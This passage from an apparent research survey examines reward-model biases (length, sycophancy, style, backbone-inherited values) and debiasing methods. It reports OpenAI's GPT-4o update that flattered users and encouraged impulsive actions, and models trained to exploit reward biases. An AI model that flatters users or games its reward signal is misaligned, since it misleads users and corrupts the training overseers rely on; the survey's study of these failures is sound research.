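Sycophancy may also be connected to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that responses exploiting the two biases occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also recognised the other, and a language model trained to exploit only one bias came to exploit both. If this holds widely, measuring each bias separately could miss how they act together during training.

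### Familiar writing styles

A reward model might also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response is of a language model m by

s = log(probability that m gives to the response) / (length of the response in bytes).

They subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other language models, so a positive result means the response is more typical of m than of the other models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the reward across 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts.

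| Reward model | Average size of the correlation, ten language models | Correlation for Qwen2.5-7B | Correlation for its own backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | – |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The average correlations are weak. Squaring them suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, though the figure for Qwen2.5-7B's style is 3% to 14%. The reward models do not consistently favour their own backbone's style. For example, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rewards correlated more with Llama-3.1-8B's style (0.17) than with Qwen3-8B's.

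Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn such preferences from comparison data that contain many responses by the same model families. This cannot fully explain the result for the DeBERTa reward model, which is from 2023, a year before Qwen2.5 appeared. Its positive correlation with Qwen2.5's style must come from features that Qwen2.5 shares with older text. The test also does not control for response quality, so part of the correlation may exist because responses in that style are better.

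### Separating the backbone from the data

The DeBERTa reward model differs from the newer ones in architecture, pretraining text, and preference data, which is older and was not curated against length bias. Comparing their results therefore cannot isolate the effect of better pretraining. Isolating it would require training DeBERTa on the newer preference data or a newer backbone on the old data.

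The other four models allow better comparisons. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline. Among them, the two Qwen models differ mainly in size, and the two 8-billion-parameter models differ mainly in model family. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B have closely related backbones but different pipelines. The table shows how each measure changes from the first model named to the second.

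| Measure | Larger size: Qwen 0.6B to Qwen 8B | Other family: Qwen 8B to Llama 8B | Other pipeline: Skywork-Llama to AllenAI-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for verbose solutions, points | +2.1 | −6.4 | +17.5 |
| Loss of accuracy from hedging, points | −7.5 | +4.0 | −4.5 |
| Variation over positions A–D, points | −4.4 | −0.8 | +3.7 |
| Agreement with a wrong suggestion, points | −19.4 | +7.1 | +27.5 |

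The larger Qwen model is less biased on three of the four measures. Its rate of agreement with wrong suggestions and its position bias are both about 45% lower, and its loss from hedging is about a quarter lower. The penalty for verbosity is no smaller. One possible reason is that a more capable model can better identify the right answer despite a wrong suggestion or the option's position, but learns a preference built into the training data just as readily.

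The pipeline affects length and sycophancy more than the backbone does. Changing the pipeline shifted agreement with wrong suggestions by 27.5 points, a larger shift than increasing model size thirteenfold produced. The two developers' data may not be the only cause, since a pipeline also includes the training procedure and the choice of starting model.

All these comparisons use only one reward model of each kind, so they don't show how much reward models vary between training runs. Inference models trained with different random seeds could differ widely on HANS. For sycophancy, the researchers also tested each model on a different set of questions, because they kept only those it had got right. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's set probably contained harder questions, so the true effect of size may be larger than 19 points.

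### One dataset, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

In a larger comparison of model sizes, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models on Qwen2.5 backbones with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 15 million comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For each question, they sampled two answers and treated the one with more net votes as better. They trained every model with the same data source, learning rate and batch size.

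Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models could detect responses that look good but are flawed. One test set had factual errors inserted into the responses, and two others contained well-written answers that were off-topic, incomplete or wrong. The loss on all three fell as a power law with training data, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. The loss also fell as the backbone got larger. They suggest that the weaknesses reported in earlier reward models may come from too little training data.

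Neither larger models nor more training data clearly improved results on test sets of subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, reporting that their models became more neutral about style, including length, as training scaled up, while some of the human and AI judges behind these test sets favoured longer or richer responses. A reward model can therefore score worse on such a test set after losing a bias that the judges still have.

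This is better evidence for an effect of scale than two Skywork models can give, but "scale" here combines backbone size with the amount of preference data. A model growing more neutral as training continues doesn't show that a larger backbone would be more neutral after the same training. StackExchange votes also differ from the comparisons developers usually use to train chatbot reward models, and may contain weaker or different artifacts.

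The same team also kept the backbone fixed and varied the data, training Qwen2.5-7B separately on 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites. On the original RewardBench, it scored 84.4% with data from StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. These scores measure overall accuracy rather than any one bias, but they show how much the source of preference data can still affect a modern backbone.

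### Artifacts in a reward model benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of UNMASK, their tool for discovering surface patterns, to RewardBench 2. They ran it separately on the benchmark's six parts and looked for features that predict whether a response is the preferred one or a rejected one. In the table, the last column is calculated from the odds ratio and the share before it. If p is the share of responses with the feature that have the stated outcome, the odds without the feature are

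p / (1 − p) / odds ratio.

| Part | Feature | Outcome | Odds ratio | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request for personal information and a refusal phrase | preferred | 161 | 100% | – |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | preferred | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headings | preferred | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
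| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 | 81% | 41% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 72% |

The odds ratio of 161 is less precise than it looks. If every response with the feature is preferred, the true ratio is infinite, so the finite value probably comes from rounding or a small-sample correction. In the sixth part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features had a significant association.

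A strong association is also not necessarily an artifact. The safety prompts presumably call for refusing to reveal somebody's personal information, and a refusal normally contains a refusal phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words of praise or criticism predict the label because the task measures sentiment. When they edited such features out of reviews while keeping the sentiment, BERT's predictions did not change significantly for any of the 13 features tested. The fixed phrase in the maths answers is more suspicious, because announcing a step-by-step solution does not make it correct.

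They present the length and formatting results as recovering known reward-model biases, but in the Focus and Ties parts of RewardBench 2, the long responses are mostly the rejected ones. A reward model would therefore gain accuracy there by penalising length, and choosing models by such a benchmark could encourage the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the top models' rewards still rise with length on RewardBench 2 as a whole.

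Ravuru and Srivastava describe regularities in a benchmark, as the counts of negation words in MNLI did, but they did not test whether any reward model uses these features. The benchmark is also a test set, so its regularities can distort a reward model's score, but the model can learn them only if its training data contain them too.

### Reward signals in production

Developers of the largest models publish little about their reward models, but OpenAI has explained two failures. The first followed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

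OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

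An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while an agreeable one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid response leads by

0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.7 × w = 0.3 − w.

Training then favours candour if feedback has less than 30% of the weight and agreeableness if it has more. Changing the weight can therefore reverse the behaviour even if both signals stay the same.

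OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The model did well on automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users' approval was part of both the training signal and the trial, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a bias in that approval, much as MNLI's own test set could not expose the overlap shortcut.

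This is the clearest public case of a preference artifact affecting a widely used model, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the feedback signal. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

The second failure was harmless and easier to trace. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, citing OpenAI's account, reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%. The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit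 to responses outside that personality.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI's stopgap was to instruct GPT-5.5 in its coding app not to mention goblins unless they were clearly relevant.

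In both cases OpenAI blames signals it added during training rather than tendencies from pretraining. So a flawed reward signal can still shape the behaviour of a strong language model. But OpenAI doesn't give the size or backbone of the reward models in either case, or say whether a stronger reward model would have learned less of the artifact from the same ratings.

### The distance to frontier scale

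The most detailed measurements of individual biases stop at 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models are too few to tell whether sycophancy keeps falling beyond that size or levels off. The WorldPM comparison goes up to 72 billion parameters but does not separate the effects of model size and data on style. The tests are also narrow, since Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with a known answer, while the flattery in GPT-4o appeared in open-ended conversations. They also did not examine how much of each bias came from the backbone before preference training.

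## 2025 to 2026: biases that reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts training with whatever its backbone has learned, including tendencies unrelated to the preference data. These tendencies are hard to see in a single reward model, but easier if reward models built on different backbones differ in the same way as the backbones do.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Google's Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. This method, which they call exhaustive token search, is guaranteed to find the highest- and lowest-scoring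 one-token answers, while sampling responses could miss them. It is impractical for longer answers, because even two-token answers would need about 16 billion scores for Llama 3.

Four of the reward models had Gemma 2 backbones and six had Llama 3 backbones. One Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all pairs of models, the choice of backbone accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

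Most of the variance therefore has other sources, probably including the preference data. The models gave low scores to words for some identity groups, such as Jews and Black people, and Christian et al. think harmlessness training may be responsible. If so, the bias resembles the shortcut in CivilComments, where classifiers learned to treat identity words as signs of toxicity.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the contrast between love and freedom. It used a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships with others ("love", "friends", "family"). The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, each worded slightly differently, with 27 asking for the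 best thing and 27 for the worst.

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so their results overlapped a great deal. If the results follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen result from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other family about 61% of the time.

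The Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

The prompts about the worst thing help show whether a ranking reflects values, since a model might score "love" highly after any question, perhaps because the word is common. The agency and communion result passes this check because the pattern reversed, with Llama-based models now ranking communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranking agency words higher. Most of the paper's other results do not pass. In a second dictionary, with five moral categories, only words about care reversed clearly. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the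 prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a bias toward certain words than a difference in values.

The ten public models differ in size, developer and data as well as backbone. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, so size could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

### The same difference in the backbones

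If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they were built on. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared the probabilities they assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as the next token. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed for prompts about the worst thing. The versions without instruction tuning showed the same difference, so instruction tuning did not create it, just as it did not create attestation bias in prompted models. The cause within pretraining is unknown because the paper compares the models' probabilities, not their training text.

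They also compared the two language models as if one were a reward-trained version of the other. Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training model 1 on a reward r is a model 2 with

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

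r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x).

The last term, c(x) = β log Z(x), depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect which answer gets the higher reward. The paper puts β on the other side in its first formula, which changes the scale of the rewards but not the ranking. For almost any two language models, the formula gives the implicit reward that would turn model 1 into model 2, even if model 2 was not trained this way.

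This reward has a practical flaw, because it depends on the ratio of two probabilities however small they are. A ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous although neither model would ever produce the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted score is

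½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

The following numbers are invented, with p for Gemma and q for Llama.

| Token | p | q | log q − log p | Mixture-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| A stray symbol | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

Llama gives "Freedom" as an answer three times as often as Gemma does, and would give the symbol once in a hundred million attempts. The symbol's plain log ratio between the models is still eight times that of "Freedom". Weighting makes the symbol's score about ten million times smaller than that of "Freedom".

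To test the score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "duty" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original on prompts left out of training. The mixture-weighted score ranked all ten words highest. Of the eight formulas they tried, one other did equally well, but it gives a different ranking when the two models are swapped, whereas the mixture-weighted score only changes sign.

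They then applied it to the change from Gemma to Llama. "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies. "Love" came second to last for the smallest Gemma model, just above a formatting mark, and last for the two larger ones. Nobody had picked these words for the comparison, so the difference between agency and communion is among the largest between the two families on this prompt. The scores below compare Llama 3.2 3B with each size of Gemma 2, all instruction-tuned.

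| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

Christian and colleagues made 21 such comparisons, with Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them. The gap always grew with the size of the Gemma model, and it grew with the size of the Llama model with one exception.

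This growth may reflect greater certainty rather than a stronger preference. The Llama model is the same in every row of the table, so the difference grows only because larger Gemma models give "Love" a higher probability and "Freedom" a lower one. This would happen if a larger model had the same most likely word but put nearly all its probability on it. The scores also come from language models, and whether reward models on larger backbones inherit a larger difference is still untested. But nothing in these results suggests that the difference disappears with size, as reliance on word overlap partly did in language inference.

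### How much preference data offsets it

To isolate the effect of the backbone, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's preference data or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. Each model trained for two epochs with the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

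In the Skywork runs, the difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was largest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, as the preference data pulled the models towards each other. Gemma's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose and those for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, while Llama's scores for "families" and "marriages" rose and those for "accuracy" fell. The rankings then settled, and part of the gap remained. By step 4,000, about 88% of token pairs were already in their final order for the Llama-based model and about 93% for the Gemma-based one.

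Each step used 16 comparisons, so 4,000 steps covered 64,000. The gap stopped narrowing before the first pass through the dataset ended, and the second pass repeated the same comparisons. More varied data might have narrowed the gap further, and the runs with different amounts of data test this more directly.

| Backbones compared | Training | Comparisons | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
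| Llama and Gemma | Bradley–Terry | 13,000 to 77,000 | remains |
| Llama and Gemma | Bradley–Terry | 106,000 | largely gone |
| Qwen with Llama or Gemma | Bradley–Terry | up to 106,000 | remains |
| Llama and Gemma | regularised, plus Skywork data | over 630,000 | remains |

For Llama and Gemma, about 100,000 comparisons were enough, and it hardly mattered which dataset they came from. The Skywork data used to train several of the ten public reward models contain fewer comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the others did not shrink during training but, if anything, grew.

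The last row of the table describes two public reward models by another group. Their training includes a regulariser that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, which presumably also protects the word probabilities where the difference first appeared. The two models still differ markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Nobody has trained the same pair without the regulariser on as much data, so we can only guess at its effect.

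Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training cannot readily overcome such biases. Their results are more mixed, since preference training did overcome this bias for the pair of backbones they studied most. The threshold of 100,000 is also rough, because it seems to rest on one run for each amount of data, and results in language inference varied widely between runs.

The training method may have made the bias more durable. It was low-rank adaptation, which leaves the backbone's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The learning rate was a twentieth of the rate used to make Gemma favour authority, where 360 examples, repeated 50 times, changed Gemma's answers completely. The two experiments used different kinds of training and are not directly comparable, but updating all the weights or using a higher rate might remove an inherited bias with less data.

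The preference data may also provide little evidence on whether love is greater than freedom, since few comparisons between chatbot answers can depend on it. Where the data contain no relevant comparisons, training does not push the reward model away from its backbone's tendency. In MNLI, by contrast, the training examples rewarded the overlap shortcut.

### What a difference between families can show

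These experiments are good evidence that the backbone affects the reward, but they do not show which family departs from human preferences, because the 2026 paper has no human ranking of the same words. Suppose that agency words have an average rank of 90 for a Llama-based reward model and 130 for a Gemma-based one. Only the Gemma-based model is wrong if people would rank them at 90, only the Llama-based model is wrong if people would rank them at 130, and both are equally far off if people would rank them at 110. We cannot determine which case holds from the 40-rank gap between the models alone.

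A gap of zero would not prove that the models are accurate. The backbones all learned from large amounts of text, much of it probably the same, so they may share biases that a comparison between them would not reveal. When the gap closed after 106,000 preference comparisons, both models had moved towards whatever the preference data favor, including any artifacts, and not necessarily towards human preferences in general.

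In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from Eloeverything, a website where volunteers vote on concepts, people and things from Wikipedia, and reported some agreement. Making the same comparison for agency and communion words would help show which model family is further from human rankings, although the volunteers are not a representative sample.

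Testing one-word answers is another limitation. Reward models learn from full responses, and the backbone may matter more for inputs unlike the training data, such as single words. The 2025 paper also searched for longer high-scoring answers, of up to nine tokens, and found similar patterns, but these are still far shorter than ordinary chatbot answers. Christian and colleagues expect the bias to reach language models trained with these rewards, because it affects the highest-scoring words, but they did not train one to test this. The reward models they trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters.

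### Text from the same lineage

Reward models also show a different kind of inherited bias when they judge full-length responses. In the paper that introduced the *RewardBench 2* benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer text written by the language model they are built on. For each of 977 prompts, they collected one response from each of eight language models and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank the eight responses. Tulu 3 is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training Llama.

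A reward model may rank its own backbone's text highly just because that text is good, so Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Tulu. Quality alone would not explain this difference, since better responses should rank higher under every reward model. The effect was slight but statistically significant. Fein and colleagues found that reward models do not consistently favour their own backbone's style over other styles. The two findings are compatible, because a reward model can rank its backbone's text higher than other reward models do and still rank another model's text first.

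The preference data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include responses by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained on Skywork's data did. But the backbone still had an influence when Malik and colleagues separated the models by training data.

Training after pretraining also shapes these biases. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so any difference in the text favoured by reward models built on them must come from that training. Later training also affects how well reward models perform. With identical preference data, a reward model scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2 when built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, 68.2% on an early Tulu version of it, and 72.8% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

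Whether the backbone or the data matters more depends on what the test measures. The table shows the best reward model for each combination on the maths and Focus parts of the benchmark. Focus tests whether a model notices that a response is off-topic.

| Backbone | Maths, Tulu data | Maths, Skywork data | Focus, Tulu data | Focus, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (early version) | 62.3 | 60.7 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
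| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 |

On Focus, changing the data added 7 to 22 points, while the backbones differed by at most 10. On maths, Qwen scored highest with both datasets, beating the worst backbone by 11 points with Skywork's data but only 2 with Tulu's. Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's own models are strong at maths. With 183 maths prompts, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

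The backbone also mattered when reward models were used to train a language model by reinforcement learning. An early Tulu 3 8B averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before it was trained separately with each of 17 reward models. Nine reasonably accurate reward models from Tulu's own lineage, trained on matching data, raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than any of these nine, but training with them raised the average to only 54.5 to 56.4. When the same reward models were used to choose the best of 16 responses by that Tulu model, the Llama-based ones did best. They could therefore judge Tulu's text well enough, but something in their scores made them a poor guide for training it, and the experiments do not show what.

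### Reward models that differ only in a random seed

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in architecture, size and training text, so comparing them cannot show how small a change in pretraining is enough to alter a reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size. The seed set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common source. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

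The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data, with standard deviations of about 1 percentage point or less. They disagreed more on other text. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, whether the responses were summaries of online posts or chatbot answers. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and this gap remained in larger models. The preference data thus left much of the models' behavior undetermined, and that behavior depended partly on chance differences in pretraining.

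Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel some of their errors if the models make different ones. Eisenstein and colleagues used groups of five 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose among 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with an unselected one from the same summarising model.

| Reward used for choosing | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
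| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining removed about a third of the losses, compared with about a seventh when only the preference training varied. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model used as a judge also found the groups of reward models better than single ones.

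Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. After reinforcement learning on the averaged reward, summaries became twice as long. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, so training had exaggerated a weak artifact. About half of the chatbot's answers came to use a list format. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers had this format, so a simple link between lists and better answers cannot explain the result. The reward models may have learned to value something that lists usually contain, or they may have inherited a preference for lists from pretraining. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because all five backbones were pretrained on text from the same source.

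### A parallel result for language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar influence of the backbone in language models that had gone through preference training. Their method comes from research on politeness. A model reads that somebody has tasted a friend's cake and privately gives it, say, one star out of five, and then picks what that person would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". An equation developed for human speakers explains such choices by a weighted sum:

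total value of a remark = w₁ × how informative it is + w₂ × how good it makes the listener feel + w₃ × how well it presents the speaker.

The third part concerns whether the speaker comes across as honest or kind. Fitting the equation to a model's answers gives estimates of the three weights.

Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in all eight combinations of model, two preference datasets and two training methods. They repeatedly measured how much weight the models gave to goals such as being informative, and found the largest changes in the first quarter of training. The dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on being informative in both models. But with every dataset and method, Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative than Llama and a lower one on self-presentation. The reward models that Christian and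 colleagues trained from different backbones also changed early in training but did not converge.

The exception was another quantity in the equation, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. It ended at about the same value for all four combinations trained by reinforcement learning. All four used the same reward model, which was built on Llama 3, so a reward model may override some of a language model's tendencies while leaving others in place.

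Both papers find that the backbone has a lasting influence, but their results do not form a consistent picture of each model family. Qwen-based reward models scored words about relationships higher than Llama-based ones did, whereas the Qwen language model generally gave less weight than Llama to making the listener feel good. The comparison is limited because the models differed in size and because naming love as the greatest thing is different from sparing a friend's feelings. Still, a preference among single words seems to be a poor guide to how a model will respond to people in conversation.

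Papers by other researchers, including *Reward Bias Substitution*, now cite the result on reward models, but as of October 2026 no independent group seems to have repeated the controlled training. Christian and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so repeating the experiment with several seeds, larger backbones and a human ranking of the words would be fairly cheap.

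## 2024 to 2026: what targeted debiasing achieves on reward models

On HANS, most debiasing methods helped RoBERTa less than they helped BERT. The same comparison for reward models requires scores before and after debiasing for each backbone, which few papers report. Two of the papers discussed here do, and together they cover four methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained new reward models on modified preference data, while Fein and colleagues corrected the activations of already trained reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues debiased four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, but report only averages over the four. Another method, ODIN, changes the architecture to separate length from quality.

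### Adding comparisons to the preference data

Srivastava and colleagues call their method Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers so that one attribute gets better or worse, which produces pairs with a known winner. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so training treats the pair as a tie:

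tie loss = −½ × [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)].

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Scoring one answer higher for its length or formatting therefore raises the loss, even if nobody has identified that feature as a shortcut. RRM, an earlier method, also adds comparisons that include responses to other prompts, but it doesn't use the targeted rewriting.

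The researchers used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train reward models on three backbones. Some models are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and score each response separately, while others compare two responses directly. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with each gain over ordinary training also shown as a share of the headroom.

| Backbone | Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | RRM's gain | Crome's gain |
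|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Bradley–Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 1.4 (4%) | 6.9 (20%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bradley–Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 5.5 (20%) | 8.1 (30%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 4.3 (21%) | 6.3 (30%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 12.5 (27%) | 16.9 (37%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 3.9 (18%) | 5.0 (23%) |
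| Gemma 2 9B | pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 1.3 (7%) | 6.6 (35%) |

The steady decline seen on HANS does not appear here. Among the Bradley–Terry models, Crome added about as many points to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma as to the smaller one, and closed more of the larger model's headroom. The biggest gain, 16.9 points, was on a pairwise model that had hardly learned the task, scoring 54% after ordinary training. The share of headroom that RRM closed rose with the size of the Gemma model in one design and fell in the other.

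Crome's gains also differed across parts of the benchmark. For the Bradley–Terry models, in the order of the table, the gains rose on safety (9.8, 10.9 and 14.8 points) but fell on a set of difficult chat comparisons (15.4, 12.4 and 7.0 points).

RewardBench measures overall accuracy, so these gains are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge that Gemini put into the rewritten answers. When a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote them, Crome's lead over RRM on the pairwise 9B model fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. A more direct test, reWordBench, changes the inputs in 23 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. In the experiment with Gemma 3's rewrites, the 9B model scored 60.0% on this test after ordinary training, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome.

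Bharadwaj and colleagues did measure individual biases. They took training pairs in which neither response had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the finished reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, sometimes adding a few hundred ordinary examples. To test the result, they recorded how often the reward models preferred the version of an answer with more of the feature, and how often their choice differed from that of the majority of three people. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

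| Feature | Preference for the version with more of it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the results for vagueness and jargon are clear improvements. Before debiasing, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophantic answers somewhat less than people did. Every added training pair marks the response with the feature as worse, so training lowers the preference for that feature regardless of its starting level. For lists and sycophancy, this probably moved the models away from human judgments, though both increases in disagreement could be chance. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so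 overall accuracy would not have shown this difference between features.

### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues left the preference data and the training alone. Their method changes the activation vector h that the backbone produces at the last token, just before the reward model turns it into a score. To find the direction in which length changes this vector, they collected activations for verbose correct solutions (h⁺) and concise correct solutions (h⁻) to the same questions. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

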